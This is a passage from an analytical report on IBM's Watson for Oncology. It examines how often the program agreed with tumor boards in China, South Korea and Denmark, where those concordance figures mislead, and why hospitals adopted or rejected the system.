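Other mismatches involved factors that Watson did not take into account. One Changsha patient had stage III lung cancer and active tuberculosis. Watson recommended the standard chemotherapy and radiation, which could have let the tuberculosis spread rapidly, so the doctors treated the infection first. In another Chinese study, Watson ruled out a drug combination for a colon cancer patient because of one poor kidney test result. The doctors suspected the abnormality was temporary, repeated the test a week later and went ahead with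 the drugs.

The agreement rates leave out patients whom Watson could not handle. In Changsha, there were 33 such patients out of 182, and counting them as failures lowers broad concordance from 66% to 54%. In Qingdao, Watson did not cover 63 of the 373 patients the researchers first identified.

The 91% agreement in Shanghai has a different complication, because Watson changed during the study. *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy* (Aikemu, Xue and colleagues, 2021) describes how doctors at Ruijin reviewed the mismatches and sent suggestions to the developers. The developers added a genetic test within four months and a risk assessment for stage II cancer within eight. IBM had not yet answered two other suggestions. Agreement then rose for most types of treatment, though it fell again for three of them in the last 50 cases.

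This is some support for IBM's claim that hospitals could adapt Watson. But if users correct a program to match their own practice, it will agree with them more, whether or not their practice is better.

### Did doctors change their minds?

Two papers on the same 1,977 Chinese breast cancer patients come closer to testing Watson as an adviser. The patients, from a national database, either had metastatic cancer or faced a high risk of recurrence, which made many of the decisions difficult. Ten oncologists, from trainees to chief physicians, each judged about 198 cases without seeing Watson's answers.

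Xu, Sepulveda and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial intelligence treatment decision support for complex breast cancer among oncologists*, found that 56% of the doctors' choices matched Watson's recommended treatment. Trainees agreed with it most often, at 68%. The doctors followed the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an American alliance of cancer centers, in 96% of cases. Watson followed them in 82%, even though it was supposed to incorporate them.

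The doctors then saw Watson's options and could revise their choices. *Effect of an Artificial Intelligence Clinical Decision Support System on Treatment Decisions* (Xu, Sepúlveda and colleagues, 2020) reports that the doctors changed 105 decisions, or 5%. They cited Watson's treatment options as the reason for 63% of the changes and patient details that the program had highlighted as the reason for 23%. Experienced doctors were about as likely to change their minds as junior ones.

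Suwanvecho and colleagues cite this study as showing that guideline adherence rose from 89% to 97%. Those figures probably describe only the 105 decisions that changed, where the rise would represent about eight patients. They cannot describe all 1,977 patients, because changing 5% of decisions cannot raise adherence by eight percentage points. Across all patients, adherence rose by half a point.

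Even the small effect is hard to credit entirely to Watson, because no comparison group reconsidered its cases without the program, and doctors who look at a difficult case twice may change their minds anyway. The study used old records, so the changes didn't affect anyone's treatment. At least one author worked for IBM.

Watson might have had more influence on doctors with less expertise. In the New Jersey test by McNamara and colleagues, breast cancer specialists changed 6% of their decisions after seeing its advice, while oncologists who specialized in other cancers changed 39%. The second group's agreement with Watson rose from 76% to 95%. The Chinese studies mostly took place in large city hospitals with experienced cancer teams, which probably needed Watson least.

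### Survival in Qingdao and Shanghai

Tian and colleagues followed their 235 stomach cancer patients until January 2019. Patients whose treatment matched one that Watson accepted survived for an average of 30.0 months, and the others for 16.4. After adjustment for stage, HER2 status and how abnormal the tumor cells looked, patients in the matching group died at a little over a third of the rate of the others (hazard ratio 0.374, 95% confidence interval 0.220 to 0.634).

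Watson's advice cannot have caused this difference, because the tumor board had chosen the treatments and the patients had received them before anyone entered the cases into Watson. At most, the result could mean that the treatments Watson accepted worked better than the others.

Even that is doubtful. About 21% of the matching group had stage I or II cancer, compared with 8% of the other group. The analysis adjusted for stage, but doctors also depart from standard treatment when a patient is frail or has an unusual tumor, which stage does not capture. Also, about half of the mismatches came from S-1 plus oxaliplatin, which Tian and colleagues describe as similarly safe and effective. If they are right, Watson's failure to list it can hardly explain why patients in the other group died so much sooner.

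Aikemu and colleagues found a similar pattern in Shanghai. Median survival was 29 months in the mismatched group, while more than half the patients in the matched group were still alive when the study ended. The researchers thought older age and more complicated disease were probably crucial factors.

### The pooled rates

Zhou and colleagues combined nine studies from China, South Korea and India, with a total of 2,463 patients. Strict concordance was 52.7%, almost the same as in Bumrungrad's blinded review. Broad concordance, available for eight of the studies and 1,807 patients, was 81.5%. The 81.5% figure has an error somewhere, because the matches they list by stage add up to 84%.

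A bigger problem is that 1,000 of those 1,807 patients came from Manipal, including the 638 breast cancer patients for whom it reported 93% concordance. The other 807 patients were in China and South Korea, and their broad concordance was roughly 69% to 75%, depending on which total is correct. Stomach cancer had the lowest concordance in the pooled data, at 58% broad and 30% strict.

Agreement still varied widely in later studies. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, a 2026 review, covers 26 studies of Watson, in which agreement ranged from 23% to 96%. Agreement was generally lower for advanced cancers, for older patients and where access to the recommended drugs was limited.

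### What became of Watson in Thailand and China

Aikemu and colleagues wrote in 2021 that Watson was "not yet commonly used in practice" at Ruijin, nearly four years after the hospital began testing it. The figure of 70 Chinese institutions may therefore reflect access to Watson more than reliance on it.

It is unclear when the Chinese hospitals stopped using Watson, or how long Bumrungrad kept it after the panel met in 2019. IBM sold Watson Health in January 2022, so continued use in either country is unlikely. China has since produced an alternative called CSCO AI, named after the Chinese Society of Clinical Oncology. Researchers have tested its breast cancer advice, like Watson's, by measuring how often it agrees with a tumor board.

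## Gachon in South Korea and Rigshospitalet in Denmark: weak agreement and rejection

Gachon University Gil Medical Center, a large hospital in Incheon, near Seoul, was the first in South Korea to adopt Watson and began using it with patients in December 2016. Uhn Lee, who ran the program, expected AI to enter every field of medicine. If the change was inevitable, Lee said in the STAT investigation that Scientific American republished, "then why don't we just start early?"

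Gachon also wanted to attract patients, since many Koreans with cancer prefer the big hospitals in Seoul. Kim Young-bo, the neurosurgeon who persuaded Gachon's management to adopt Watson, saw new technology as a way for smaller hospitals to compete with the country's five largest. According to Yang (2018), in *Gil Medical Center develops AI, robots, IoT wards*, this was why Gachon branded itself as the first Korean hospital to use Watson.

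Pusan National University Hospital adopted Watson in January 2017, mainly because local patients were taking high-speed trains to Seoul for treatment, according to Korea Biomedical Review's *Hospital introduces oncology, genomics for 1st time in Korea* (2017). Konyang University Hospital in Daejeon adopted it that April. Gachon, Pusan and Konyang then formed a consortium with three other users: Daegu Catholic University Medical Center, Keimyung University's Dongsan Medical Center and Chosun University Hospital. Lee, the consortium's first chairman, said that seven Korean hospitals had adopted Watson and there would soon be ten, Korea Biomedical Review reported.

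Shin Soo-yong, a professor at Kyung Hee University, said in 2017 that hospitals seemed to have bought Watson "mainly for publicity reasons" and would do better to fix their electronic records first, according to Korea Biomedical Review. *Concordance Assessment and Satisfaction of Medical Professionals for the Artificial Intelligence Watson* (2019) gives this view some support. It includes a survey of 54 Gachon staff, who rated publicity for the hospital as Watson's greatest strength and gave the program 6.7 out of 10 overall.

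Lee described other benefits. At Gachon, the patient sat in a room with five doctors while a screen displayed Watson's treatment options. Lee said this weakened the custom of deferring to the most senior doctor, because a junior colleague could point to the survival figures on the screen. Patients also received a packet of these options and supporting articles, so they could read about the choices and perhaps disagree with their doctors. These benefits don't depend on Watson choosing better treatments than the doctors do, but nobody seems to have tested whether they were real.

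### The rates at Gachon

Gachon's doctors published at least five sets of results between 2017 and 2019.

| Published | Cancer | Patients | Strict | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Colon | 340 | — | 73% |
| 2017 | Stomach | 185 | — | 49% |
| 2018 | Colon | 656 | 48.9% | 65.8% (probably broad) |
| February 2019 | Stomach | 65 | 41.5% | 87.7% |
| March 2019 | Colon and rectal | 69 | 46.4% | 87.0% |
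| December 2019 | Various | 126 | — | 96.0% |

The 2017 figures come from *Use of a cognitive computing system*, a conference abstract by Shin, Lee and colleagues (2017) that Andrew Norden, then at IBM, co-authored. IBM described the 73% as agreement in "high risk" colon cancer, but the patients had stage II, III or IV disease. Agreement was 85% for the 250 patients having chemotherapy after surgery and 40% for the 90 whose cancer had spread to distant organs. If the two groups had been the same size, the overall rate would have been about 62%.

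In *Assessing Concordance With Watson for Oncology*, Lee, Ahn and colleagues (2018) studied 656 colon cancer patients from 2009 to 2016, probably including many of the same people. They focused on strict concordance, which was 48.9%. They also counted 65.8% of cases as "acceptable", presumably by adding the amber options.

The two smaller studies from early 2019 show most clearly how much agreement depends on whether treatments Watson listed "for consideration" are counted. *Early experience with Watson for oncology in Korean patients with colorectal cancer* (Kim, Woo and colleagues, 2019) reports that 32 of 69 decisions matched a "recommended" treatment and another 28 matched one "for consideration". Counting those 28 raises agreement by 41 percentage points. For stomach cancer, *Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2019) reports "recommended"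 matches for 27 of 65 patients and "for consideration" matches for 30 more, which raises agreement by 46 points.

Gachon's strict rates are close to the 46% that Manipal found for breast cancer before its second review. Tupasela and Di Nucci contrast agreement of about 40% in South Korea with rates as high as 96% in studies that IBM supported. That comparison exaggerates the difference between the countries, because the Korean rate is strict and the 96% rate is broad.

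The measure does not explain all of the differences, because broad concordance for stomach cancer at the same hospital was 49% in the 2017 abstract and 88% in the 2019 paper. The patients were different, and Watson's advice may have raised agreement in the later group by influencing the board. Choi and colleagues write in one place that the board had already made its recommendations when Watson analyzed the cases, but in another that it made its final decisions with reference to Watson's options.

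The same problem affects the 96% agreement from December 2019. That study compared Watson's options with the final decisions of doctors who had taken part in consultations with Watson. If the screen influenced senior doctors as much as Lee claimed, using the program partly caused the high agreement.

### S-1 and other reasons for disagreement

Half of the strict mismatches in stomach cancer involved S-1, a chemotherapy drug that Korean doctors used routinely and American doctors did not. For patients with stage II or III cancer whose surgeons had removed the whole tumor, Watson recommended chemotherapy combined with radiation in some cases and capecitabine with oxaliplatin, two chemotherapy drugs, in others. Gachon's board prescribed S-1 alone.

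That happened in 19 of the 65 cases. If Watson had marked S-1 as "recommended" for those patients, strict concordance would have risen from 27 to 46 out of 65, or 71%. S-1 was probably amber for many of them. Only eight of the board's 65 choices failed to match even an amber option, so at least 11 of the 19 S-1 cases must have been broad matches. The disagreement was often about which acceptable treatment should come first. In Qingdao, by contrast, Watson did not offer the local S-1 combination.

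The Korean doctors' preference deserves serious consideration. Choi and colleagues report about 29,000 new stomach cancers a year in South Korea, over 4% of the world total, and longer survival among patients there than in Western countries. The New York trainers appeal to experience, which for stomach cancer favors Gachon. But the longer survival may partly reflect earlier diagnosis, so it does not prove that S-1 is the better treatment.

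Other mismatches arose because Korean national insurance covered some drugs only in certain combinations. Watson recommended trastuzumab with chemotherapy combinations such as FOLFOX for HER2-positive stomach cancers. Insurance did not cover those pairings, so Gachon's board chose other chemotherapy. Choi and colleagues put 11 mismatches in this group but list only nine HER2-positive patients in the study, so one of the counts must be wrong. In three more cases, the patient refused an expensive drug that insurance did not cover.

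One 72-year-old man with a history of heart disease had a recurrence of stomach cancer. Watson offered three drugs, each combined with carboplatin, but insurance covered none of the combinations. A mismatch like this doesn't show which treatment is medically better, but it matters to a hospital deciding whether to buy Watson, because treatments that patients cannot afford are of little use to them.

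Doctors in Pusan had to make the same check by hand. After Watson returned its list, they looked up whether Korea had approved each treatment, whether the hospital could get the drug and whether insurance would pay. Taewoo Kang, the breast surgeon there, said it was hard to follow Watson's first suggestion if the drug cost around 10 million won (about $9,000). Kang spent 20 to 30 minutes on each patient when using the program.

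Differences between Korean and American guidelines explain less of the disagreement in colorectal cancer. Gachon's board followed the American NCCN guidelines in 97% of cases. Watson followed them in 88% or 93% of cases (Kim and colleagues give both figures in different parts of their paper). The guidelines usually allow several treatments, and Watson often recommended a different one from the board. For example, it tended to rank older drug combinations above those containing oxaliplatin or bevacizumab.

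Insurance coverage also affected treatment even when Watson and the board agreed. Both recommended regorafenib for some patients with stage IV rectal cancer, but some of these patients received an older chemotherapy drug because regorafenib was expensive and the government did not pay for it.

In the study of 656 colon cancer patients, strict concordance was 64% for patients under 70 and 20% for those aged 70 or over. A likely reason, given by Kim and colleagues, is that Watson did not recommend oxaliplatin for patients over 70 because it can damage the nerves. If Gachon's doctors were more willing to use it, Watson's recommendations were more cautious than theirs. This is the reverse of the lung cancer case in Bangkok, where the panel thought Watson's choice too toxic for a 75-year-old. Kim and colleagues found no significant effect of age among their 69 patients, but the sample was small.

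Watson also advised monitoring alone for stage II colon cancers with microsatellite instability, even if the patient had other signs of high risk. Kim and colleagues say most doctors might give chemotherapy in such cases. They also cite several studies that support Watson's advice, in which stage II patients with this feature did not benefit from the standard drug. This disagreement may partly explain why strict concordance was only 32.5% for stage II patients with risk factors in the larger study.

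IBM's answer to local differences was to adapt the program. The 2017 abstract described this as already possible, but Choi and colleagues were still asking for it two years later. Both early 2019 papers tested version 16.9, which Gachon was running in 2016 and 2017, so they cannot show whether later versions suited Korea better. In the staff survey, doctors and nurses still criticized Watson for ignoring Korean insurance costs and ethnic and cultural differences, which suggests that the problem persisted.

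Nan Chen, who managed the Watson program at Bumrungrad in Thailand, told STAT that the hospital's doctors saw little point in training Watson on their own treatments only to have it recommend the same treatments back to them. Watson needed less adaptation at hospitals whose doctors already used American guidelines. Jeng-Fong Chiou of the Taipei Cancer Center in Taiwan expected it to be useful there for that reason, although Taiwanese patients often received lower doses.

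### Results from other Korean hospitals

Konyang reported more than 90% agreement across 279 patients in 2017, but only 50% for stomach cancer. Korea Biomedical Review reported that the hospital took this as a sign that its doctors were ahead of Watson in treating that disease. Only 12 of the patients had stomach cancer, so the true rate could be from about 20% to 80%. Just over half of all the patients had breast cancer, so their results dominated the overall figure.

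The highest strict rate in South Korea, 92.4%, came from Chonnam National University Hwasun Hospital. *Artificial intelligence and lung cancer treatment decision*, by Kim, Park and colleagues, reported this rate for 405 lung cancer patients from 2018. But the study compared only four broad types of treatment: surgery, radiation, chemotherapy with radiation, and drug treatment. If the board chose immunotherapy and Watson recommended chemotherapy, the researchers counted a match. This explains why agreement was 100% for metastatic cancer, where nearly everyone receives some kind of drug. The researchers did not compare individual drugs because Watson listed many at once and the options changed quickly.

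Agreement was lower when the type of treatment was in doubt. For stage III non-small cell lung cancer, for example, it was 81%. Some of those patients were too old or ill for the treatment Watson recommended, and others preferred a different one. Gachon's studies compared specific drug combinations, so Chonnam's 92% does not mean that Watson suited Chonnam better.

At Daegu Catholic, broad concordance was 74% for 200 colorectal cancer patients from 2016 to 2018. Patients whose treatment matched Watson's advice went 36 months before their disease worsened, compared with 20 months for the others. As in Qingdao, the board had decided without seeing Watson's advice, so the difference is not evidence that Watson helped.

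### The decline of Watson in South Korea

By June 2019, Watson for Oncology was "quickly losing popularity" in Korean hospitals, according to *Konyang University Hospital adds Watson for genomic data analysis* (Song, 2019). Song did not name any hospital that had stopped using it or explain the decline. Konyang, by contrast, still had Watson for Oncology and had just bought a second IBM product, which interprets genetic tests.

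Tupasela and Di Nucci are wrong about Gachon when they write that the Korean test hospitals, after finding low agreement, had little interest in using Watson in everyday care. Gachon, which they cite for its low agreement, was already using the program with patients and published a study of those consultations at the end of 2019. Their source was a 2018 news article about South Korea's major hospitals, which may have meant the large Seoul hospitals Gachon was trying to compete with.

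None of the Korean hospitals that used Watson seems to have announced when or why it stopped. Their doctors' complaints are well documented: Watson recommended drugs that insurance did not cover, suggested treatments that Korean doctors considered outdated, and took little account of a patient's medical history. Any of these could have led a hospital to stop, but no hospital is on record as citing any of them.

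Cost is also a plausible reason. The consortium had planned to campaign for insurance payments for AI-assisted treatment, and one of its members said the hospitals would try to have Watson recognized as a new medical technology. Without such payments, a hospital would have had to justify the expense through better care or more patients. The publicity was probably worth less once several hospitals could advertise the same program. These explanations are inferences, as is any suggestion that the low concordance rates drove hospitals away.

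Gachon almost certainly does not use Watson for Oncology today, since IBM has sold Watson Health. The hospital's last known study of the program, from December 2019, proposed using its findings to develop a Korean version. It is unclear whether Gachon stopped using the program soon afterward or continued until IBM withdrew.

### The test at Rigshospitalet

In 2017, oncologists at Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen, Denmark's leading hospital, tested Watson by running 31 "virtual patients" through it and comparing its advice with the hospital's own treatments. About a third of the recommendations matched Danish practice, a third were somewhat similar and a third were completely different. One doctor told Tupasela and Di Nucci that the advice in the last group was "seriously flawed". The hospital then decided not to buy Watson, and STAT reported that the low agreement was the reason.

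The Danish doctors blamed Watson's American origins. Leif Jensen, who directed the center that included the oncology department, told STAT that Watson gave too much weight to American studies and too little to large European and international ones. Another doctor said Americans considered some studies important that Europeans would completely discard. The doctors particularly trusted research from the Nordic countries, where national registries record every cancer patient. They considered American studies less representative because the United States has no comparable system.

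This is a good reason to doubt that American results will apply to Danish patients, but a weaker reason to reject an American randomized trial, which can be sound without a national registry. Memorial Sloan Kettering replied to STAT that the literature it supplied to Watson included international journals such as The Lancet and the European Journal of Cancer. That does not fully answer Jensen, since European journals can publish American studies and the attached articles did not determine the ranking. Watson also did not account for Denmark's national guidelines, and that alone may have caused many of the mismatches.

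The test had only 31 cases, with about 10 matches, so the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to a half. Rigshospitalet did not publish the study, and accounts of it leave out the types of cancer, how the doctors decided that advice was flawed, and whether the judges knew which treatments came from Watson. There were also no patient outcomes to show whether Watson's or the doctors' treatment choices were right.

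The often-quoted 33% also counts only full agreement. If the partly similar recommendations resembled Watson's amber matches elsewhere, counting them as agreement would have raised the rate to about two-thirds, close to the 66% for lung cancer in Changsha. The remaining third would still have been a serious concern for a hospital deciding whether to pay for the advice.

Gachon kept using Watson even though its strict agreement rates of 41% to 49% were not far above the 33% at Rigshospitalet, which rejected it. Their decisions probably depended as much on what each hospital wanted as on the agreement rates. Gachon was competing with better-known hospitals and valued Watson for attracting and informing patients, while Rigshospitalet was already Denmark's leading hospital and wanted good treatment advice. Some Danish doctors thought Watson might still help departments with less expertise, but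 the test did not include any.
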